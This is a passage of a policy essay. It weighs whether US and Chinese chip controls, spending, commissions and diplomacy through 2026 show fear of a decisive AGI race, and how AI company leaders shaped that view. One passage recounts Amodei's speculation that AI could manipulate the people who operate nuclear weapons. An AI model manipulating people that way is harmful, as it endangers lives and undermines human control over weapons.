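Actions are better evidence of belief than speeches because leaders have to give something up to take them. The leader in the earlier example, with p at 0.2, u at 0.5 and L at 100, faces an expected loss of 10, on a scale where nuclear war is 100. If withholding chips from the rival cut that loss by even a tenth, the benefit would be 1, or a hundredth of the loss from a nuclear war. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, earned about $17 billion in China in the year to January 2025, which was less than 0.06 per cent of American output. A president with these beliefs would give up those sales at once, and would accept a lot of Chinese retaliation too.

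A president who allows the sales therefore probably doesn't hold these beliefs, but he might. He may not know how capable the rival's AI is, or Congress and industry may keep him from stopping the sales. He may also be trying to delay a conflict. Stalin sent Germany grain and oil until the night Hitler invaded in June 1941, partly because the Red Army wasn't ready and he hoped to put off the war. Or the president may think that chip controls don't work, in which case he wouldn't impose them however frightened he was.

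Tough measures can also mislead. For decades during the Cold War, the United States and its allies kept advanced computers and machine tools from the Soviet Union, though they did not believe that either technology would decide who ruled the world.

### Chips for China

Training an advanced AI takes huge numbers of specialised chips, so withholding them is the easiest way for the United States to slow a Chinese AGI project without violence. American policy on chip exports has changed direction several times.

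| Date | What Washington did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted sales of the fastest AI chips and the tools for making them | China was using them for weapons, military planning and human rights abuses |
| October 2023 | Added slower chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rule | Closing loopholes |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20, a still weaker chip made for China | It might end up in a Chinese supercomputer |
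| July–August 2025 | Let Nvidia sell the H20 and pay the government 15 per cent of the revenue | Keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology |
| December 2025 | Agreed to sales of the much faster H200, with 25 per cent going to the government | American jobs and leadership in AI |
| November 2026 | Required licences for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Stopping Chinese companies from getting round the controls |

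None of these reasons mentions AGI. Buchanan's account of the Biden White House suggests that some officials had it in mind anyway. The controls did target the most advanced AI. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes them as part of an effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get for frontier models.

Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell the H200 chip to China is the hardest to reconcile with a fear for national survival. The H200 has more than six times the raw computing power of the H20. Trump attached conditions, including government approval of customers, and excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers using American technology and deprive Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, of customers. A president could believe this and still fear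 a Chinese lead. But the strategy gives China more computing power now in the hope of weakening its chip industry later, which would be a serious mistake if AGI were two years away.

Trump also had reason to fear retaliation. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets for cars and missiles. Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the decision to allow H20 sales to a deal over magnets. So Trump may have allowed the sales as much from weakness as from indifference. Even so, a president who won't risk a magnet shortage to slow Chinese AI seems unlikely to risk nuclear war to stop it, unless he becomes much more worried about it.

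### The November rule

The newest control is fairly strict. It applies when a data centre anywhere in the world, or a group of linked ones, provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H200s. By comparison, the largest American data centres have hundreds of thousands of chips. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on to China.

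The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls, but it announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written this rule (BIS, 2026). This unusual arrangement suggests that people close to the president wanted the rule, but they may have been responding to a scandal rather than to any new fear about AGI. Lawmakers were investigating spying allegations involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the allegations were likely to help bills restricting chip sales, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). After the rule came out, China could still buy Nvidia's H200 chip with a licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

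In November 2025, the same rule also formally abolished a licence requirement for exporting certain model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. The Biden administration had created the requirement that January, and Trump's officials had already said they wouldn't enforce it. The requirement wouldn't have stopped a spy, but a government that feared a rival's AGI would have had good reason to keep it.

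### The fight in Congress

Congress has been keener on chip controls than Trump. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded lawmakers to drop the Gain AI Act from the annual defence bill. In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks got a tougher measure, the AI Overwatch Act, into the Senate's version of the next defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Beijing called the proposed curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

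On 3 December Tim Scott, the last senior lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed to attach three chip measures to the defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, sets out their terms:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
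- The Chip Security Act would require makers to track where exported chips go.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allies 150 days to adopt similar rules.

These measures would cost less than they appear to. Nvidia has already told investors to expect no revenue from China and has stopped selling the H200 there. Negotiators also softened the part that would hurt an ally most, so that ASML could keep servicing restricted machines in China with Washington's permission. Congress can stop a chip sale, but the president would decide whether to bomb a data centre, so the votes are better evidence of lawmakers' views than of his.

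### Public money

The Manhattan Project took about 0.4 per cent of American output in its most expensive year. The same share today would be roughly $125 billion a year.

A congressional commission called in 2024 for a Manhattan Project to reach AGI, but the government has not started one. Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, but the order that created it does not mention AGI. The mission connects the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data with AI so that researchers can train specialised models and automate experiments. Its goals include progress in fusion, new materials and biotechnology. The department announced $320 million for it the next month, about a four-hundredth of what the government would spend in a year if it devoted the same share of GDP to it as it did to the Manhattan Project.

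Other federal spending on the most advanced AI is also small. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. A draft bill from June 2026 would have given the government's AI testing centre $100 million a year, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The armed forces spend far more on drones and other autonomous weapons, but leaders don't have to believe in AGI to fund those.

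Comparing government spending on AGI with the Manhattan Project is a little unfair, because no company would have built an atomic bomb on its own. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend around $650 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres. That is about 2 per cent of American output, five times the Manhattan Project's share. A president who thought AGI was vital could reasonably let investors pay for it, but would probably want more say in who built it and how it was protected from theft.

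### Guarding the laboratories

The American government mostly leaves AI companies to protect their own models. In spring 2026, a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Yet the order Trump signed that June made government testing of companies' models voluntary. Transformer quotes Dave Kasten as saying that Anthropic had been using its Mythos model internally for about a month before the government knew of it.

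During the Second World War, the US Army ran the atomic laboratories, censored scientists' letters and kept most workers from knowing what they were building, and Soviet spies still got the design of the plutonium bomb. AI companies today fall well short of the security needed to stop a top-priority operation by a major state, and they probably can't reach it without help from the intelligence agencies. If the US government believed that a stolen model could cost the country its independence, its neglect of the companies' security would be hard to explain. It may be starting to see the danger, since the National Security Agency is reportedly using the Mythos model for cyberattacks, but it could value the model as a weapon without thinking it decisive.

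### What Beijing has paid for

China's government has put more of its own money into AI. Bank of America estimated that it would invest up to 400 billion yuan (about $56 billion) in 2025, or nearly 0.3 per cent of China's output, which is not far below the Manhattan Project's share. But the estimate covers data centres and other infrastructure for the whole industry, and Beijing wants much of that industry to put AI into factories, hospitals and phones. In 2024 it also set up a 344 billion yuan fund for computer chips, which China would want even if it had no interest in AGI.

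Beijing's treatment of American chips is more revealing. Regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over possible security flaws in the H20, and later discouraged companies from buying it. In November, Reuters reported that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. A year later Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said China had placed few orders for the H200, according to AsiaOne. He thought the Chinese were trying to build their own chips and were probably many years behind.

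If Xi expected AGI within a few years and thought it would decide which country survived, he should have wanted every H200 he could get. Instead he seems to have accepted slower AI progress to give Chinese chipmakers customers. Fear of American "back doors" or of depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off might explain part of this, but both fears make most sense for someone preparing for a long contest.

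Beijing tries to keep its AI experts' knowledge in China. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, fearing they would reveal secrets or be detained by the Americans. The news site The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Transformer notes that China has also extended its trade-secret protections to data and algorithms. The Soviet Union went much further to keep its bomb program secret, building closed cities that didn't appear on maps, whereas DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download.

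### The Washington summit

Trade produced the most concrete results when Trump hosted Xi in September 2026. The two sides extended their trade truce by two months (*Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington*, 2026). They also agreed to work on tariff cuts covering $30 billion of goods from each country, and China promised to buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal (Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

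The United States and China set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but it was unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They announced no limits on what either country could build. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Neither side announced progress on Taiwan, and ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists Taiwan and technology competition among the questions they left unresolved.

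Some analysts thought the AI channel would matter more in the long run than the tariff truce (The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026)). They may be right, but a hotline requires little of either government, and a leader can want one without thinking AI threatens his country's survival. What governments ask for in return for concessions is better evidence of their priorities. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, on the leaders' meeting in May, concluded that Beijing wanted to head off tariffs and export controls and to have Washington put pressure on Taiwan. Neither government is known to have offered the other anything valuable in return for slowing its AI development.

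Neither side let AI disrupt ordinary diplomacy. Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen three days after Washington published the November chip rule. Bessent said afterwards that the United States wanted to "de-risk" its economic ties with China rather than cut them.

### Survival, rank or prosperity?

These actions best fit a concern with national rank, followed closely by a concern with prosperity. Selling China the second-best chip while keeping the best makes sense if the United States wants to stay ahead and profit from its lead, but it would be reckless if the second-best chip could help China gain a decisive advantage. Beijing's decision to build its own chip industry fits a country that dislikes depending on its rival and expects to compete for decades.

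Each government can also draw conclusions from the other's behaviour. A Chinese official who saw Washington allow chip sales as part of a deal over magnets would have little reason to think an American president would start a war over AI. An American official who saw China leave H200s unbought might decide that Beijing wasn't racing to AGI. Both should be wary of relying on such conclusions for long, because Washington went from blocking the H20 to approving it in about three months.

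## How did US commissions come to describe AI as a race with China?

In 2021 a commission created by Congress warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. In 2024 another told Congress to race for AGI, though it offered almost no evidence that China was racing too. Both mostly feared that the United States would lose its lead in AI. Congress had asked them to study threats to national security, so it was natural for them to describe AI as a contest between countries.

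### What a commission can do

A congressional commission is a group of outsiders whom Congress appoints to study a problem and recommend solutions. Its advice is not binding, but it can do much of the work for busy members of Congress. According to its final report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) included draft bills and executive orders with its advice. A senator could copy a page of the draft legislation into the annual defence bill.

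A commission's instructions also affect what it finds. The defence act that created NSCAI in 2018 required it to recommend ways of using AI to meet American security needs. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), created in 2000, must report every year on how trade with China affects national security. A body with that job is unlikely to conclude there is little to worry about. Its warnings may still be right, but the fact that it issued them is only weak evidence of a threat.

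### Schmidt's commission

Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who later co-wrote the MAIM proposal, chaired NSCAI. His deputy was Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the commissioners, according to The Washington Times (2021), and they included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

The commission published its 756-page final report in March 2021. ASIS International's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation* quotes its central claim, that China has the "might, talent, and ambition" to become the world's AI leader within ten years if trends do not change. VentureBeat noted that the commission also warned that America could lose its military technical superiority in the same period.

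The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) described a competition to adopt many technologies, not a race to build AGI. Its *The Final Report* summarises sixteen chapters without mentioning AGI. The commission wanted the Pentagon to lay the foundations by 2025 for using AI widely, and wanted American chipmaking to stay at least two generations ahead of rivals. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* says that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon". Unlike a moon race, which ends when somebody lands, the competition the commission described might never end.

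Several of the commission's ideas became law, at least in part. Congress used the 2021 defence act to set up a task force the commission had recommended on sharing computing power with academic researchers. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gave chipmakers $39 billion in factory grants and a 25 per cent tax credit, though the commission had asked for a 40 per cent credit. The same act created a technology directorate inside the National Science Foundation instead of the separate agency the commission wanted. Congress did not create the commission's proposed academy for government technologists. The chip shortage of 2021 and fears about Taiwan would probably have led Congress to fund the factory grants even without the commission.

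Its influence also lasted. In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators adopted its target of $32 billion a year for non-military AI research.

When NSCAI closed in October 2021, Schmidt paid for a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which, unlike a commission, doesn't have to shut down after it reports. Ylli Bajraktari, listed as executive director in NSCAI's *Staff List*, became its president, and Work joined its advisers. The project's first major report, in 2022, treated the years from 2025 to 2030 as decisive. It described a defeat in which China controlled the world's digital networks and supplied its most important technologies. The United States would lose a great deal of rank and wealth in that scenario, but it would still exist.

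### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The USCC has twelve members, chosen by the party leaders in both houses of Congress. A Reuters story carried by ThePrint described the commission as known for hawkish proposals. In November 2024 it made 32 recommendations, and MeriTalk reported that the one on AGI came first. USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) urged Congress to set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI.

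The government would sign long contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The Pentagon would give the project's supplies a "DX rating", which obliges firms to fill those orders before any others. The commission was less clear about what the project was supposed to build. It defined AGI as AI "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, which is how most people use the term. But it added that AGI would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to superintelligence.

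Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Critics quickly pointed out that the commission's own report mentions AGI only where it recommends racing for it. The chapter does contain a lot of evidence about Chinese AI:

- China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.
- Subsidies for chips and a huge programme of data centre construction in western China.
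- A study of almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from 2020, of which 119 appeared to involve AI. The largest group was for autonomous vehicles.

This shows that China wants powerful AI and intends to use it in war, but not that the government was trying to build AGI, let alone build it first. Much of the chapter even suggests otherwise. It puts the United States ahead in advanced chips, computing power and models, and cites Alibaba's chairman, who thought Chinese firms were at least two years behind. It also cites research showing that China struggled to use AI on a large scale.

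The chapter contains some careless mistakes, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. These are embarrassing for a commission proposing a national AI programme, but they don't show that it is wrong about China.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, gave a better argument in an interview with Axios (2025). He had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that China was ahead. He also said he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government. He was in effect arguing for insurance, since even a modest chance of a Chinese lead might justify a large programme if that lead would be terrible.

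No evidence could count against this argument, because it implies that America should race even if China seems not to be racing, in case China is hiding something. Unlike most insurance, racing could also provoke others, since a public American project to win an AGI race might persuade Beijing to start one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four assumptions behind the case for racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give its owner a decisive advantage, that national security depends on who gets it, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. The commission offered the least support for the last assumption, which is also the one that American policy could make true.

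In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, told Axios that the timing was "really quite helpful", since the new administration was considering tighter export controls. The model was good evidence that Chinese engineers were catching up, but it gave little indication of what Xi wanted them to build.

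Congress never created the programme. Schmidt himself argued against an AGI Manhattan Project in the MAIM paper, because rivals might respond with sabotage. The defence act passed in December 2025 instead told the Pentagon to set up a committee to study advanced AI, including AGI.

### Factories and data

The commission's later work has been less about AGI. Its 2025 report described quantum technology as a race, urging Congress to aim for "Quantum First" by 2030. On AI, the report focused on how Chinese industries help each other improve. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) developed this idea, arguing that free Chinese models make it cheap to use AI in factories and robots, which then produce data from the physical world that American companies can't easily get.

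By August 2026 Kuiken, now vice chair, was calling a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation, according to an account of a Reuters interview by the Chinese news site Guancha (2026). The commission's annual report followed in November with 30 recommendations, and Radio Free Asia (2026) named AI, chips and data security as the report's main concerns. The two technology chapters in USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) cover how China turns data into "assets and ammunition" and how it is trying to control every layer of AI, from chips to finished models. A country with these concerns should build factories and collect better data, which is very different advice from racing to a finish line.

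### The House Select Committee

The House of Representatives created its Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in January 2023. The committee, made up of sitting representatives, can hold hearings and investigate, but it has to persuade other committees to take up its bills.

The committee has heard very different views of what China wants. At a hearing in April 2026 on the theft of American AI, Mahmood described an escalating Chinese "assault" and put China's best models about seven months behind America's. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told the same hearing that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI as a powerful tool. Magnier (2026) reported in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* that in June some witnesses warned about Chinese spying and others cautioned against broad anti-China measures.

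Some members have worried about AGI itself. At a hearing in June 2025, Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether any country, including the United States, might lose control of an AGI system.

In November 2026 the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee published a joint investigation. *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares the models to Huawei equipment, which small American phone companies bought because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later spent billions of dollars removing. The investigators think China is giving its models away to make other countries dependent on them, and has begun charging for some of what used to be free. They also attribute much of China's apparent progress to copying American models. If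 they are right, China is a dangerous supplier but isn't close to a decisive advantage.

### What do they fear losing?

NSCAI mostly feared that the United States would lose its leading position. Its *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* says that the country with the strongest economy will be best placed to "seize the mantle of world leadership", so prosperity matters largely because it brings power. In its 2024 chapter, the USCC similarly expects the leader in important technologies to tip the balance of power and grow rich. It adds that Chinese progress could weaken deterrence in the Pacific, which would endanger Taiwan well before the US mainland.

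The language of survival appears occasionally. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* quotes NSCAI's warning that AI would extend an enemy's reach into the United States as missiles once had. Mike Gallagher, the Select Committee's first chairman, opened its first hearing by calling the rivalry with China "an existential struggle over what life will look like in the 21st century". He was talking about the whole rivalry, not just AI, and "what life will look like" is a broader and vaguer worry than national survival.

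The commissions wanted more research money, more engineers, better security and fewer chips for China, which fits a fear of losing rank. A president who accepted all of this would believe that a Chinese lead could do the United States great harm, but he would have learned little about the probability that AGI could defeat a nuclear power, which is p in the rule for attacking.

### Were they exaggerating?

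The Nation's headline accused NSCAI of ramping up a military technology race. Others think Washington has misunderstood which race China is in. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) argues that limited resources and Beijing's priorities have pushed Chinese developers towards other kinds of progress. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, notes that China's plan to lead in AI by 2030 comes up in almost every congressional briefing. The plan's 2030 target was a core AI industry worth a trillion yuan, and China appears to have reached that figure already without coming to dominate other countries.

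Schmidt, Bajraktari and Work moved together from NSCAI to its private successor, so when the two bodies agreed, Congress was partly hearing the same people twice. That repetition can make a claim look better supported than it is. Helberg was advising Palantir's chief executive while he sat on the USCC, and later joined Trump's State Department. But Jason Matheny, another NSCAI commissioner, became head of RAND in 2022, and RAND has since published some of the most detailed arguments against the idea that AI would give one country a decisive advantage, including Fearon's.

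The commissions' defenders have a good case about how close China was to the United States in AI. CNAS's *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) praised NSCAI for starting a national technology strategy that the country badly needed. NSCAI was also more moderate than its critics suggested. It said America could compete without ending joint research or cutting off all technology trade, as Klein reported in the *South China Morning Post*. People who warned in 2021 that the American lead was shrinking were right. The estimates in the USCC's 2024 chapter put Chinese companies one or two years behind, and Mahmood's 2026 estimate was seven months.

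The claim that Beijing was racing to AGI has held up much less well, but it has lasted longer than the programme it was meant to justify. Rendall and colleagues still cite the 2024 recommendation as an example of the American belief that a race is under way. Chinese officials may take the recommendation more seriously than Congress did. When a USCC delegation visited China in July 2026, the first visit in seven years, Kuiken complained that it couldn't get many of the meetings it wanted. According to Guancha, Denis Simon, who studies Chinese technology, explained that Beijing sees the commission as a participant in American policy rather than a neutral investigator. An official who sees it that way could easily read its call for a Manhattan Project as a statement of Washington's intentions.

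## How have AI company leaders shaped governments' view of the race?

AI company leaders have mostly strengthened Washington's existing belief that the United States is in a race with China. They have probably had more effect on what officials think the race is for. Anthropic and OpenAI had both spent years warning governments about China catching up. When Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in September 2026, and OpenAI's agreed with him, Trump refused because he didn't want China to catch up.

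Technology leaders were warning the US government about Chinese competition in AI years before ChatGPT was released. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, citing the *New Yorker*, reports that in 2017 Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. It adds that one official decided this was just a sales pitch. Testifying before the Senate in 2018 after a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs the company (now Meta), warned that restricting work on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

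### The case for a democratic lead

Altman set out the best-known version of the argument in the *Washington Post* in July 2024. He wrote that either the United States and its allies would spread AI's benefits or authoritarian governments would use AI to entrench themselves, and that there was "no third option". He warned that if those governments took the lead, they would spy on their own citizens, build new cyberweapons and make foreign companies hand over user data. These would be serious losses, but none would end American independence. Altman wanted tighter security at AI companies, far more data centres and power plants, and clear rules on exports. He also wanted to keep talking to China, and suggested AI might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

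Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went much further that October in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed that democracies form an "entente", an idea he credited to a RAND draft, to build AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. As Transformer describes the plan, authoritarian countries could either become liberal democracies and share in the economic benefits, or face armies with better AI than their own. Amodei hoped this might bring about an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept their advantage permanently.

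By January 2026, Amodei was writing about conquest. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he imagines AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and compares a war between a state that has it and one that doesn't to a war between humans and mice. He isn't sure that nuclear weapons would protect the weaker state, because AI might find its submarines, manipulate the people who operate its weapons or disable the satellites that warn of an attack. He accepts that all this may prove impossible, but thinks too much is at stake to rely on that. Fearon's chapter answers most of these worries, but offers no remedy for an AI that could manipulate missile officers.

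Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Two months later he co-wrote the more cautious MAIM paper.

OpenAI's submission to the White House that March mentioned China more than 30 times. Transformer found that OpenAI used the rivalry to support every policy proposal in it, including one to let AI companies train on copyrighted work. In an August 2026 essay quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Zuckerberg stressed the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

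### How long would a lead last?

Altman and Amodei disagree about how lasting a lead in AI would be. Altman thinks it has to be defended year after year, as in any industry, and he compares AI to electricity and the internet. OpenAI likewise argued in its submission that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. Amodei thinks the next several years are critical, because each generation of AI can help design the next, which may make the leader very hard to catch. A country that falls behind can recover if Altman is right, but may never be able to if Amodei is.

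Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that the race has no finish line after which a lead becomes permanent, and notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. It estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from more than a year to two or three months, although the United States was tightening its chip controls for much of that time. Amodei could reply that these figures come from a period when people still did most AI research, and that the gap would change differently once AI did it.

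The company leaders also want the lead for different purposes. Altman wants other countries to use American AI and absorb the values that come with it. Amodei wants democracies strong enough to contain autocracies and limit how they use AI on their own people. Wang told Congress that the country quickest to put new technology into its armed forces would win. His view is closer to Sullivan's worry about slow adoption than to a belief in decisive advantage. The phrase "slow geopolitical rivals" could fit any of these aims.

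### From an essay to a war

None of these leaders has called for an attack on Chinese laboratories, but their arguments could change a president's estimates. Suppose he puts p, the chance that China gains a decisive advantage, at 0.05, and u, the chance that it would use the advantage to do the feared harm, at 0.5. With s at 0.8 and L at 100, an attack would avert an expected loss of 2, which is less than the loss of 4 from war in the milder version of the earlier example. If Amodei's essay persuaded him to raise p to 0.1 and u to 0.8, the expected loss averted would rise to 6.4 and he would attack.

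Amodei's remedy has the opposite effect. He calls refusing to sell China chips and chipmaking tools perhaps the most important single step anyone can take. If the president thought this would halve p, the figure would fall to 3.2, and he would leave China alone. The danger is that a president accepts Amodei's fears and then stops believing that chip controls work.

Chinese leaders can read these essays too. They would find Amodei recommending that democracies' intelligence services use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and suggesting, as a stronger version of his view, that autocracy may no longer be acceptable to people once powerful AI exists. Amodei says he admires the Chinese people and wants strict limits on what democracies do with AI. But the Party puts its own survival first, and the phrase "eternal 1991" would not reassure anyone in Beijing, because 1991 was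 the year the Soviet Communist Party lost power.

Some Americans also associate Amodei's plan with hegemony. *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, published in Arena Magazine, admires his 2024 essay and says the future it describes might secure the long-term hegemony of Western democracies. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark argues that the strategy is bad for American security and reports that some people privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China".

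A Chinese official might treat Amodei's views as more than one businessman's opinion, since Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as part of American state power, and Anthropic supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies. It has had a $200 million Pentagon contract, according to The Decoder. But Anthropic was in a dispute with the Trump administration for part of 2026, so an official who followed the news closely would know that Amodei does not speak for the president.

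Even the milder remedy carries some risk. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* predicts that a China cornered by technology controls would look for leverage over the United States, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, raised the possibility that talk of a race could make conflict more likely. Such talk may also weaken the position of people in China who want to be careful. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when Trump's AI Action Plan came out in 2025. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard for Chinese advocates of safety guardrails to argue their case.

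### Did they persuade Washington?

In an April 2026 paper, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim describe technology figures as "power brokers" in the AI race. Lu describes how well connected these figures are in an article for Transformer that draws on the paper. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, was previously a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, was a managing director at Scale AI. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and Altman personally gave the same amount.

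Officials also need the companies' expertise. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* notes that the leading labs hold most of the knowledge about how to develop new models and where those models fail. Altman has access to politicians across the political spectrum. Transformer reports that on one visit to Washington in mid-2026 he met Trump officials, the Republican Speaker of the House, the House Democratic leader and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders.

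Company leaders' connections gave them a chance to persuade officials, but don't show that any official changed his mind. The timing suggests that the essays had less effect than people assume. Biden's first chip controls came in October 2022, before ChatGPT and two years before Amodei's entente essay. Transformer, citing *Wired*, traces the controls to a group of officials, including Jason Matheny and Ben Buchanan, who had overlapped at Georgetown's CSET and the White House science office. The foundation then called Open Philanthropy funded CSET and RAND, had earlier given OpenAI $30 million and had close links with Anthropic. It is also Transformer's main funder, though Transformer's article is unflattering about its influence. So some of the same ideas probably reached the White House through staff and research grants before company leaders made them famous.

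OpenAI's submission shows the same problem. It asked the government to speed up data centre construction and use more AI, and Trump's Action Plan promised both four months later. But OpenAI was answering a request for ideas that followed Trump's January order on AI "dominance", and it used language it knew the White House liked to ask for what it wanted. The plan left out copyright, though Trump took the companies' side on it in a speech the same day.

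By May 2025, politicians in both parties spoke of beating China in AI. At a Senate hearing that month, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both did so, and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for regulation "that does not slow us down", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). It is hard to tell whether company leaders had persuaded politicians or the other way round.

### Nvidia against Anthropic

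Company leaders have shaped governments' views of the race most where they disagreed with each other. Nvidia called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Amodei compared this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. Both wanted America to win, but they disagreed about whether winning meant having the most customers or keeping the most powerful AI away from the Chinese government.

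The Trump administration mostly sided with Nvidia. David Sacks argued for the company's position from inside the White House, and Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump in July 2025, a few days before the company announced that it could sell the H20 chip to China again. The timing doesn't prove that Huang changed Trump's mind, and China's threat to cut off magnets may have mattered more. But the episode is better evidence of influence than shared vocabulary, because the government reversed a decision it had made three months earlier.

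Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the shift partly to American technology companies, which had made about as much money as they could behind the export controls and were looking for markets abroad. Nvidia's argument made the race sound less frightening, since a president who thinks he is competing for customers has little reason to attack a rival. If he agrees with Amodei, he has to consider what happens if China gets chips anyway.

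### Belief or self-interest?

The leaders who talk most about China often have a commercial interest in the subject. Scale AI won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, around the time Wang was pushing for more Pentagon spending on AI. After publishing essays in 2024 on beating China to superintelligence, Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres and reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* read Altman's article as hinting that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* argues that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

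Chip controls also benefit Anthropic, because they hold back its Chinese competitors and leave more chips for American buyers. The Decoder notes that critics accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition.

The companies can answer that their warnings may be true even if they profit from them. China did publish a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and its models have nearly caught up. Transformer grants that some advocates are true believers with legitimate concerns. Amodei has also said things that seem to go against his company's interests. He ranks AI companies among the main threats, since they could use their products to brainwash millions of customers, and he wants the public to watch them closely. He wrote that it was awkward to say this as the head of an AI company.

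Amodei could be sincere and still be wrong about China. A commercial interest doesn't show whether a company leader believes his own warnings, but it helps explain why officials most often hear the warnings that please investors or defence buyers.

### The slowdown that Trump refused

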